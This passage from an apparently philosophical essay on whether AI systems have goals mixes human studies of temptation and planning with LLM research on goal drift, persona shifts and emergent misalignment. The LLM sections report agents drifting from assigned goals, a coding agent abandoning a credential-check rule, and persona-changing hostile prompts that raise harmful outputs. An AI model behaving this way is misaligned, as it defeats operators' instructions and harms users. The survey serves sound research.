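Here $u_t$ is the benefit in period $t$, and a $\beta$ below 1 represents a bias towards the present. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, give an example with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$. A virtuous option brings 25 in its first period and 200 in its second, while a tempting one brings 100 in each. If both start now, the virtuous option is worth $25 + 100 = 125$ and the tempting one $100 + 50 = 150$, so the person prefers the tempting one. If both start one period later, the virtuous option is worth 112.5 and the tempting one 100, so the person prefers the virtuous one.

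### Snacks, Greek letters and money

Read and van Leeuwen offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack and had them choose a week in advance between fruit and less healthy food such as chocolate and crisps. A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again. About 70 per cent of the 99 people who had picked fruit switched to a less healthy snack, but only about 5 per cent of the other 101 switched to fruit. If people had been changing their minds at random, the switches should have been about as common in both directions.

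Failure to foresee hunger doesn't explain this. Some participants made both choices just after lunch, and 62 per cent of those who had first chosen fruit still switched. The size of the effect is less certain. Many participants felt they should stick to their original choice, and the researchers reminded them that they could have any snack they wanted. In a later Dutch study, reported in Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008), only 27 per cent of those who intended to choose fruit switched after a week.

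People also put off unpleasant work. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) had students divide tedious tasks between two dates a week apart. The tasks were copying blurry Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris. A week before the first date, the 80 students in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to that date. When they could choose again on the day, they assigned 24.1, or 9.3 per cent fewer. The researchers estimated $\beta$ at 0.89 for this work but between 0.97 and 0.99 for monetary payments, which is close to no bias.

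Money is a poor test of impatience because people can borrow or save outside the experiment. Still, the students' biases for work and for money were almost uncorrelated, so someone who puts off chores won't necessarily choose to take money early. For work, the researchers classified 56 per cent of the students as biased towards the present and 29 per cent as biased towards the future.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) raise a more basic challenge to the evidence from money. In *Complexity and Time*, they argue that the hyperbolic pattern mostly comes from mistakes, because it is hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth. The pattern was stronger among people whose choices were inconsistent or who felt unsure of them, and it grew when the researchers made the problems more complex. It also appeared, almost unchanged, in problems that required similar calculations but involved no delay.

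This is a strong objection to inferring someone's impatience from a list of questions about payments. It is less convincing for the snacks, because choosing between a banana and a chocolate bar requires no arithmetic. The students' choices about tasks have another possible explanation. Gibson and his co-authors found evidence that present bias is not the only source of such changes, and that optimism could also contribute. A student who wrongly expects to have plenty of time next week has made a bad forecast but hasn't acted against her judgement.

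### Restricting one's own choices

Someone who expects to give in to temptation can remove the option in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Economists call this a commitment device. Using one is good evidence of a goal, because a person has little reason to restrict her own later choices unless she wants something that those choices might spoil.

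Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*) offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that restricted access to their own savings, and 202 of them (28 per cent) opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions suggested that they would become less patient as a payment approached were more likely to open the account. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the clients offered the account than in a control group.

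The evidence that deadlines help is much weaker. In a well-known 2002 experiment, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch gave people three weeks to proofread three texts, with a fine for each day late. Many participants set themselves earlier deadlines, which helped somewhat, but people did best with evenly spaced deadlines that the researchers imposed. Hyndman and Bisin repeated the experiment with 124 people in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (2025). About nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines did so, but neither kind of deadline had a detectable effect on errors found, days late or pay.

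Deadlines can even make people less likely to finish. Hyndman and Bisin describe an earlier experiment in which people were offered $95 to complete 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60 per cent of those with no interim deadlines finished, compared with about 40 per cent of those with weekly targets. A commitment device therefore shows that someone has a goal even if it doesn't help her reach it.

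People rarely pay for such help, though. In Augenblick and colleagues' study, 59 per cent of students chose to make their earlier allocation of work more likely to count when this commitment was free. When it cost 25 cents, 91 per cent preferred to stay flexible. Those who chose the free commitment had earlier cut their immediate work by 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 for the rest, which suggests that they were partly aware of their own weakness.

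### Several selves in one person

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a smoker who destroys her cigarettes and later goes out to buy more behaves like two people, one who wants healthy lungs and another who loves tobacco. In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin developed a model based on a similar idea, in which a far-sighted "planner" cares about the person's whole life and a series of "doers" each care only about the present. The planner manages the doers much as an employer manages staff, by changing their incentives or limiting what they can do.

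The psychologist George Ainslie describes competing interests that bargain with one another. His theory explains how someone with hyperbolic preferences can resist temptation without a commitment device. Suppose the choice between 50 now and 100 in six days recurs every ten days, and she treats today's choice as settling the next two. The three smaller rewards are now worth a total of $50 + 14.3 + 8.3 = 72.6$ to her, and the three larger ones $40 + 20 + 13.3 = 73.3$, so she narrowly prefers to wait. A rule such as "I never smoke on weekdays" may work this way, by making the choice to smoke one cigarette count as a choice about many.

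Taking the selves literally would be a mistake. In the evening, Dana remembers the morning's decision and may feel guilty about breaking it, which would make little sense if someone else had made it. The number of selves is also arbitrary, since anyone could add another for each new desire. And if the planner can give in too, by allowing the doers one last cigarette, we seem to need a second planner to explain the first one's weakness.

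If the evening Dana really were a separate agent, she would not be weak-willed, because she would be doing exactly what she wanted. The same problem arises for Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation with a language model may produce a separate agent. This would remove the inconsistency between conversations, but no agent would have goals that last from one conversation to the next.

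### Earlier and later rewards in language models

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how language models trade money against time. Each model chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a given number of months. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices. Across the models, hyperbolic curves fitted better and exponential curves fitted worse as model size increased.

This looks like a human weakness, but the researchers did not test for a reversal, which would have required adding the same delay to both options. The curve could also come from difficulty with the calculation, as Enke and colleagues argue it does in people.

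Other tests suggest that some models are patient but erratic. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports discount rates ($k$) below 0.005 for models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At the human rate, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now, and at the models' rates it is worth at least $87. Reasoning before answering made one small model more biased towards the present and a larger one more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models tested, including several that reason first, didn't trade delay against reward in the orderly way that theories of discounting predict. Such models have no stable discount curve from which to predict a reversal.

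Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take account of a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years for someone who needed results within one to five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, yet the small model Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time, though the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

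The small model's internal activity still arranged time spans in order, from seconds to centuries. The model contained information about the deadline, but that information barely affected its choice. This is not yet akrasia, because representing a deadline is not the same as judging that one option is better.

In all these tests, the delay was only a number in a prompt. No model waited for a reward or faced the same choice again once the reward was close, so none of the tests is a real counterpart to the snack experiment.

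### Models that work out the better action and take another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) report the closest parallel to akrasia in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They put Google's Gemma 2 models in an imaginary room of coloured buttons, each with its own average reward, and told them to collect as much reward as possible. A player has to try unfamiliar buttons to learn which is best, even though each trial may bring a smaller reward than a familiar button would.

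A standard solution scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus for having been tried less often. In its usual form, the score is

$$\bar r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average payout of button $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The researchers asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them.

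The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its replies, but it pressed that button in only 21 per cent of those replies. In 58 per cent of them, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing.

The errors followed a pattern. In total, 79 per cent of these presses went to the button with the highest score, either overall or among those the model had tried. When the researchers had every button pressed once at the start of a related experiment, the model did almost as well as the standard solution. We would expect this from a system that pursues payouts but avoids unfamiliar options. The smallest model behaved more habitually. After many repetitions of one action, it chose that action 96 per cent of the time, even when the payout was poor.

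These are fairly old and small models, and further training on the game made the two smaller ones explore more and lose less. The gap may be smaller or absent in current agents.

### Akrasia, imitation or a fault of execution

The greedy presses resemble present bias, since the model takes a known reward now and passes up information that would increase its rewards later. But they could also be slips, as when a driver works out the quickest route and then turns towards the office out of habit. Or the model could be imitating people, who often announce a diet and then describe breaking it.

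An akratic agent has a goal that it fails to serve, so a critic can't call the model akratic and then use its lapses to show that it has no goals. A slip also implies that the model was aiming at something. Only imitation would leave open whether the model has any aim beyond producing plausible text, and the coloured buttons offer little human drama to imitate. The model may still have been copying a simpler pattern, such as repeating whatever had worked earlier in the record.

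Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the model its calculation beside its action and letting it choose again. If it had slipped, it should correct its action. If it was imitating human weakness, its lapses should depend on the character in the prompt, and be more frequent for a tempted student than for a disciplined monk. If it is akratic, it should maintain that the other action was better and still not take it, especially when the tempting reward is large and close.

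The test could also include a commitment device. A coding agent might plan to run a slow check on its program at the end of a job, then have the chance to skip it. If it often skipped the check, researchers could let it give up a few of its remaining steps to lock in the check beforehand. They would also need to offer a lock that forces it to skip the check, in case it accepts whatever it is offered. If the agent gave up steps only for the useful lock, that would be strong evidence that it has the goal of a working program and knows something about its own tendency to skip the check. Most of the students in Berkeley wouldn't pay 25 cents for their commitment device, so an agent's refusal would be little evidence that it lacks the goal.

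## Plans and intentions that keep conduct steady

People whose preferences shift from hour to hour still catch flights and finish degrees. The philosopher Michael Bratman attributes much of this steadiness to intentions, which he treats as commitments to plans rather than as strong desires. If he is right, a researcher who measures only preferences will miss much of what keeps people's behavior steady.

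### What an intention does

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people form intentions about the future when they could cross each bridge as they come to it. One reason is that deliberation takes time, which is often short at the moment of action. Another is that people need to coordinate with each other and with their own other activities. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, and the intention does several jobs:

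1. It settles a question. He stops weighing up which day to leave, and his wife can plan to meet him.
2. It raises a problem about means. He now has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport.
3. It filters his options. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also intends to see an old friend that afternoon, so he compares only the cab and the bus.
4. It controls what he does. If he has settled on a cab at six, then at six he looks for one.
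5. It resists reconsideration. He doesn't reopen the question of Sunday without a reason.

Intentions also have to meet standards that desires don't. A person can rationally want to spend Sunday evening both on a plane and at a concert, but can't rationally intend both while knowing they clash. Someone can want to see Japan for years and do nothing about it, but if she intends to go in April, she should have thought about a ticket by the end of March.

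An intention can settle a matter even when a person has no preference. According to a review of Richard Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton points out that people often decide without judging any option the best, because they are indifferent, can't compare the options or have no time. Most of the experiments on language models asked them to rank outcomes, which is closer to asking what someone would like than what they intend. To test for an intention, a researcher would have to check whether an agent that has adopted a plan works out the steps the plan requires and avoids steps that would defeat it.

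### When sticking to a plan is irrational

Davidson thought an intention was like an interim report on what seems best at present, so a person has no general reason to keep to it once the facts look different. Bratman thinks this ignores the time and effort it takes to reconsider. Suppose a man has decided to go to the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might choose a concert, but the gain could be smaller than the trouble of changing his plans. He can't calculate this every time, so he relies on habits about when to reconsider. Bratman judges these habits by how well they serve a person's aims in the long run, and thinks it is reasonable to keep an intention when a good habit leads someone to keep it.

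Even a good habit of keeping to plans will sometimes give a bad result. If someone can plainly see that he would do better to change his plan, keeping it seems irrational. Bratman agrees, and holds that he should reconsider unless he has reason to distrust his own judgement.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this answer. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could form the intention. Edward McClennen argues that a resolute person would stick to the plan and drink, and could therefore win the money. Bratman replies that drinking would be silly once you have the money. The same problem arises when you want others to trust a promise that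 you will later be worse off for keeping.

### Temptation and resolutions

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, considers someone who prefers to have only one glass of wine at dinner because a second ruins her evening's work. During dinner, she briefly prefers to have a second glass, just this once. Bratman gives two reasons why she could rationally keep to a one-glass policy. The policy organises her conduct over many evenings, while the passing preference concerns only this one, so the policy has a better claim to represent where she stands. She also knows she would regret drinking the second glass and would be glad if she refused it.

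The argument from regret depends on a person identifying with her later point of view, which is reasonable because she will have to live with the results. An assistant whose conversation ends with its answer has no later point of view, so anticipated regret gives it no reason to keep to a plan. The argument that plans organise conduct could still apply to an agent in the middle of a long task.

Holton describes resolutions as intentions that people form partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. A young, healthy smoker has good reason to quit soon, but today's cigarette will do her almost no harm. She may as well smoke it if she has resolved to quit next week, but not if she has resolved to quit today. Puzzlingly, she seems to have created a reason just by making a resolution. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton answers that a resolution gives her a reason not to reopen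 the question. If she does reopen it, the resolution is only one consideration among many. Willpower, on his account, is the ability to keep the question closed, and it tires like a muscle.

*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that Holton's account requires a second intention not to reconsider the first, and that temptation can undermine the second as easily as the first. People also break resolutions without reconsidering them, as when Dana lights a cigarette while still resolved to quit. The evidence that willpower works like a muscle has also weakened. Holton cited experiments on "ego depletion", in which people who had just resisted one temptation gave up sooner on the next task. An earlier meta-analysis put this effect at 0.62 standard deviations, but Carter and McCullough found strong signs of publication bias in the same data and concluded that the effect may be no different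 from zero. Holton's distinction between reopening a question and changing one's mind doesn't depend on those experiments.

### Evidence that plans change behaviour

Psychologists have mostly studied one simple kind of plan, the implementation intention, which has an if-then form such as "If I finish dinner, then I will go straight to my desk." In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that such plans improved the outcome by 0.65 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen planner would do better than a randomly chosen non-planner about 68 per cent of the time. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* adds that the tests involved more than 8,000 people and that most comparison groups had already set themselves the goal, so the benefit came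 from the plan and not just from having a goal.

Later estimates are usually smaller. A more recent analysis of 642 tests found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* reports that three successive meta-analyses on healthy eating found effects of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, and that correcting for publication bias reduced the last to 0.12. At 0.12, the planner would do better only 53 per cent of the time. These three analyses also included looser kinds of planning, so they don't measure the effect of strict if-then plans alone.

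Some of the larger effects may come from how people report their own behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review in which planning had effects of 0.14 to 0.37 on objectively measured health behaviour and 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reported behaviour. *The effect of forming implementation intentions on alcohol consumption* found a reduction of 0.14 in weekly drinking and no sign of publication bias, though every study had a high risk of other biases.

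However, better studies don't always show smaller effects. In *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, the average effect was 0.31. It fell to 0.18 when small studies with unusually large results were excluded, but rose to 0.52 when studies at high risk of bias were excluded. Plans probably help, but the effect varies considerably and is often modest.

The analysis of 642 tests also found larger effects among people who were highly motivated to reach the goal, so a plan seems to support a goal more than it replaces one. Researchers think plans work by making the chosen situation easier to notice and linking it to the chosen response, which then needs little thought. The person picked that situation as a cue because it would help her, though an observer might see only a cue triggering a habit.

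### Software that commits itself

In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for software. Such programs, called belief–desire–intention systems, keep separate records of what they treat as true, which outcomes they could pursue and which plans they have adopted. On each cycle, the program updates its beliefs, lists its options, discards most of those that conflict with its current plans and carries out the next step. The 1988 design also included an override that keeps sufficiently important options even when they conflict with a plan.

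David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simulated grid to test how often such a program should reconsider its plans. Holes appeared and vanished, and an agent scored by reaching a hole in time. Bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When the grid changed fast enough, the cautious agents did better, because the bold ones kept heading for holes that had vanished. Pollack's group later replicated and extended these experiments, and also found that the value of filtering out options depended on the environment.

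A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose reconsidering costs $c$, the current plan goes out of date with a small probability $q$ at each step, and every step on an outdated plan wastes $w$. An agent that reconsiders every $k$ steps pays $c/k$ per step for thinking. When a plan goes out of date, the agent follows it for about $k/2$ more steps on average, so the cost per step is roughly

$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{q\,w\,k}{2}, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{q\,w}}$$

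If reconsidering a plan takes the time of two steps and the plan goes out of date about once in 100 steps, the agent should reconsider every 20 steps. If plans go out of date four times as often, it should reconsider every 10. An agent that changes course often may therefore be pursuing its goal in the best way available.

Bratman suggested that designers could give a program a stricter policy than a reflective person could accept. A person who sees that an exception would be better has trouble justifying the policy to herself, whereas a designer only needs the program to do well in the long run. Such a policy suits a program that can't question its own rules. But a language-model agent can read an instruction, read an argument for breaking it and weigh the two, so it faces much the same problem as the person.

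### What steadies a language-model agent

A model can internally hold something like a plan for its next few words. Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, before beginning the second line of a rhyming couplet, represented a candidate for that line's final word. When they suppressed that word or inserted another, the model usually wrote a different line that led naturally to a different ending, so the planned word shaped the words before it.

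Over a longer task, the written record is mostly what keeps a model's conduct steady, much as Shkolnikov's models kept to a secret choice only once the text contained it. Coding agents often write themselves a to-do list, and their software may save notes to a memory file and load them into the next session. Developers and users also supply standing instructions. A list or an instruction can settle what to do and raise the question of how to do it, but it depends on the model whether it then rules out conflicting options and how readily it reconsiders.

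### Goal drift in long tasks

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal as a task goes on. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and each stock served only one of these goals. For 30 trading quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score is the fall in the share of available money that the agent put into stocks serving its assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

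When the instructions simply stated the goal, the final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every model. The drift under the plain instructions may therefore not be a failure. Those instructions didn't rule out reconsidering the goal, and a human fund manager whose clients kept complaining about returns would have reason to do so.

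In a harder test, the agents first had to make money for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of making money, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the money-making phase with meaningless text of the same length, agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased the longer this went on, which suggests that agents were repeating the pattern of their own past behaviour, something like a habit. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

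Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found practically no drift under the original pressure over 30 quarters in any of the newer models they tested, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini that doesn't reason first mostly continued the drift. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. When the inherited record also included a 32-quarter temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated its drift within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

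People do something similar. In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that people who imagined inheriting money already invested in one option tended to leave it there. Neither experiment on fund-managing agents included human participants, so nobody knows how many people would recover after taking over a badly run fund.

The setting also matters. When Menon and colleagues had agents order an emergency-room queue with insured patients first, most recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund. An agent can also be too steady. When the researchers changed the fund's goal halfway through, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while Claude with reasoning usually switched to the new one.

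In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, ten times per condition. A file of standing instructions contained a rule, and comments in the code argued against it. One rule was to save time by not rechecking users' credentials before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini obeyed this rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. It showed no such drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

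Drift mainly in one direction suggests that the agent has a fairly steady leaning towards security, which the rule was holding back. But some of the comments claimed to come from security reviewers or legal staff, and the agent may have taken them as newer instructions from people with authority. It is also easier to write a convincing legal notice in favour of privacy or security than against them. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way in one condition, breaking a privacy rule under pressure, so the three models don't all lean the same way.

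### Supports from outside

Much of the steadiness in these agents depends on text that somebody else wrote. People also rely on outside supports, such as diaries, promises and employers, and Bratman notes that others are more willing to make plans with someone who keeps to them, which puts pressure on everyone to be steady. This weakens the objection that an agent's goal belongs to whoever wrote its instructions. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook serves as his memory. Whether or not they are right about memory, Otto is plainly trying to get to the museum, even though he relies on the notebook to find it.

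How much a support leaves the agent to do matters more than where the support comes from. Rails take a train to the terminus, but the train cannot find another route if they are broken. A diary entry leaves its owner to find her own way to the appointment and to take a different road if the usual one is closed. An instruction to minimise emissions also leaves most of the work to the agent, which has to look up each company's emissions and decide what to buy and sell. An agent that does this has a goal, even though the goal is written in a file.

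The file does affect what we can attribute the goal to. The same model with the opposite instruction would try to maximise profit, so the goal of low emissions belongs to the agent running this fund, not to the model in general. People also have more overlapping supports for their plans than an agent does. A woman who loses her diary still remembers roughly what she was doing and has colleagues who will remind her, while an agent that loses its instructions between sessions may have nothing else to guide it.

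People also repair their supports, by rewriting a lost list or checking an entry that looks wrong. Researchers could test for this in an agent by changing one line of its notes halfway through a job, leaving enough evidence in its other files to expose the change. An agent that was using the notes to pursue a goal should sometimes notice the conflict and correct the notes, whereas one that only follows the file would carry on with the altered goal. Researchers should test people too, since many participants in the choice-blindness experiments missed changes to their own answers.

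## Changes of persona in models and coerced or converted people

Editing an agent's notes can change its task. Other text can change the whole character a model presents, so the same weights can produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a cruel villain in another. This supports the critic's case that AI systems lack goals better than any framing effect does. If a few paragraphs can replace one set of values with another, there may be no one in the system to whom the goals belong. Pointing out that people are inconsistent too doesn't fully answer this argument, because people don't normally adopt new values on request. The closest human cases are prisoners who came to profess their captors' beliefs and recruits who converted to a new religion.

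### Role-play without an actor

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chat model as playing a part. Its instructions sketch a character, and the model continues the text as that character might. Unlike an actor who has studied Hamlet, it doesn't settle on one character in advance. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some out. The researchers compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model never picks an object, just as Shkolnikov's models had made no secret choice until they wrote one down.

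On this view, the characters can appear to have goals, but the simulator that produces them has none. A user who gets a model to make threats has therefore not exposed its true self, because "it is role-play all the way down".

Shanahan and colleagues mainly describe models before assistant training, and they say it is unclear how well the description fits afterwards. They also accept that the difference between really acting for oneself and only playing at it starts to look moot once a model can send email or move money. Suppose an agent playing a fraudster adapts its lies to each victim until the money arrives. Its behaviour is organised around getting the money, so getting the money is a goal in the sense used here, and the role-play view is then about whose goal it is.

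Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, argues that a model has one goal, whatever role it plays. We can predict what a chess computer will do by supposing that it wants to play chess, and in his view we can predict a chatbot by supposing that it wants to play the "chat game" of giving cooperative replies. An instruction to write fiction only adjusts the rules for one session. If so, a model that changes persona keeps the same goal, as a chess player does when switching from white to black.

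Frankish doesn't say the same of people, because their talk is tied to much other behaviour. A coding agent's talk is too, so his argument works better for a model that only chats.

### A default character selected by training

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that training selects a default character, which they call the Assistant, from the many that a model has learned to simulate. When developers reinforce an answer, the model becomes more likely to simulate the kind of character who would give it. They think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals, as we do with a character in a novel, even if the underlying model has none.

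They leave open whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. The model might be like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own aims. Or it might be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism picks whichever persona best serves some aim, such as keeping users engaged, even though none of the personas has that aim.

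In one relevant experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's side of a conversation in which the user flipped a coin to decide what to ask for. Heads meant a problem about dice, and tails meant help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. It also favoured the preferred task across many variations, while the version without assistant training usually gave both outcomes about equal probability.

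The Assistant's preferences therefore seem to affect text that isn't written in the Assistant's voice. But a trained habit of steering away from dangerous text could produce the same result. Pairing an interesting harmless task with a dull one would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Who or what would have the goals

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the main candidates for what it is that has a goal. Suppose a user asks a model for tax advice, has it play a detective for ten messages, and then goes back to tax.

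- If the bearer is the model itself, meaning its weights, there is one subject throughout, and everyone else who uses that model is talking to it too.
- If the bearer is the hardware, the subject may change between messages. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that one conversation can involve a shifting set of processors in several data centres.
- If the bearer is the conversation, one subject drops its aims and later takes them up again.
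- If the bearer is a persona within a conversation, the detective and the tax adviser are different subjects.
- If the bearer is a persona across conversations, the tax adviser also turns up wherever the same model has the same persona.

Beckmann and Butlin think neither persona view is easy to dismiss, but they regard the evidence as preliminary. The philosopher David Chalmers instead argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a conversation, and that these have at least "quasi-desires". *This Is So Claude!* (2026) gives a longer list of candidates, including a model together with its surrounding software, and a lineage.

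*How to Count AIs*, a paper on legal liability, identifies agents by their continuity in pursuing goals. This suits a coding agent whose job spans several conversations. But it can't answer the critic by itself, because if every new set of goals counts as a new agent, no agent can ever be inconsistent. We need some other reason to treat two stretches of behaviour as the same agent's, such as a shared memory or record of work. By that test, a chatbot's goals plausibly belong to the conversation, and a coding agent's to the model together with its notes. Most particular goals probably don't belong to the weights, since the same weights can be used in thousands of conversations with opposing aims at the same time.

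### How personas are represented and how they shift

Researchers can partly measure which character a model is presenting. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait. Researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and subtract the average internal activity $\bar h$ of one group from that of the other:

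$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. In Chen and colleagues' two small models, the farther additional training moved the activity along a vector, the more strongly the model tended to show the trait afterward, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Prompts also shift the activity along these vectors. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that prompts and training both select among characters the model can already represent.

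In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then calculated the direction from the average role to the default Assistant. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the models stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature.

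The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the reply fell on this axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. A model's position therefore depended more on what the user had just said than on where the model had been. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to their default persona.

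Hostile prompts exploit this. Prompts designed to change the persona got harmful responses from these models 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the researchers asked the same kinds of question directly. The researchers could counter much of the effect by holding the activity near its usual place:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum activity allowed along it. If $\tau$ is 5 and the activity along $v$ measures 3, the rule adds the missing 2. If it measures 6, the rule leaves it unchanged. In the two models tested, the rule cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of ability.

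#### Training on a narrow fault

Further training can change the persona in every conversation. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They also found a feature of the model's internal activity that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the retrained versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment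 with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent, and the web pages most closely linked to these features included many stories about villains.

These results fit the idea that the training selects a bad character the model could already portray. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. A model that has acquired a new character may have new goals, but there is less reason to attribute any goals to a model that can no longer hold a character steady.

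### Prisoners, recruits and a kidnapped student

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people in Hong Kong in the mid-1950s about what the Chinese authorities called thought reform. Most of the Westerners had spent one to five years in prison, where interrogators and cellmates pressed them to confess and criticise themselves. Nearly all confessed to something. A few were defending their captors when they were released, but Lifton found very few lasting converts.

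The psychologist Edgar Schein, who studied released soldiers and civilians, called the process coercive persuasion. In his account, captors first undermine a prisoner's picture of himself. The prisoner then takes on a new one, often from cellmates who have already changed, and the group's approval reinforces it. Schein thought the techniques, such as isolation, group pressure and reward, were familiar but unusually powerful because the prisoner couldn't leave. He also insisted that collaborating with captors is different from agreeing with them.

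American prisoners in the Korean War show how large that difference can be. An army study classed about 15 per cent of those who returned as collaborators. Yet only 21 of roughly 4,400 surviving prisoners, about 0.5 per cent, refused to go home, and most of them later left China. Not all of the 21 were converts. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, said he hoped for an education and an escape from racism, and others feared prosecution for informing on fellow prisoners.

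On the other side, about two-thirds of the roughly 21,000 Chinese prisoners refused to return to China. Many had earlier served in the Nationalist army, and anti-communist prisoners terrorised others in the camps. A prisoner's choice of where to live is therefore a poor measure of what he had come to believe.

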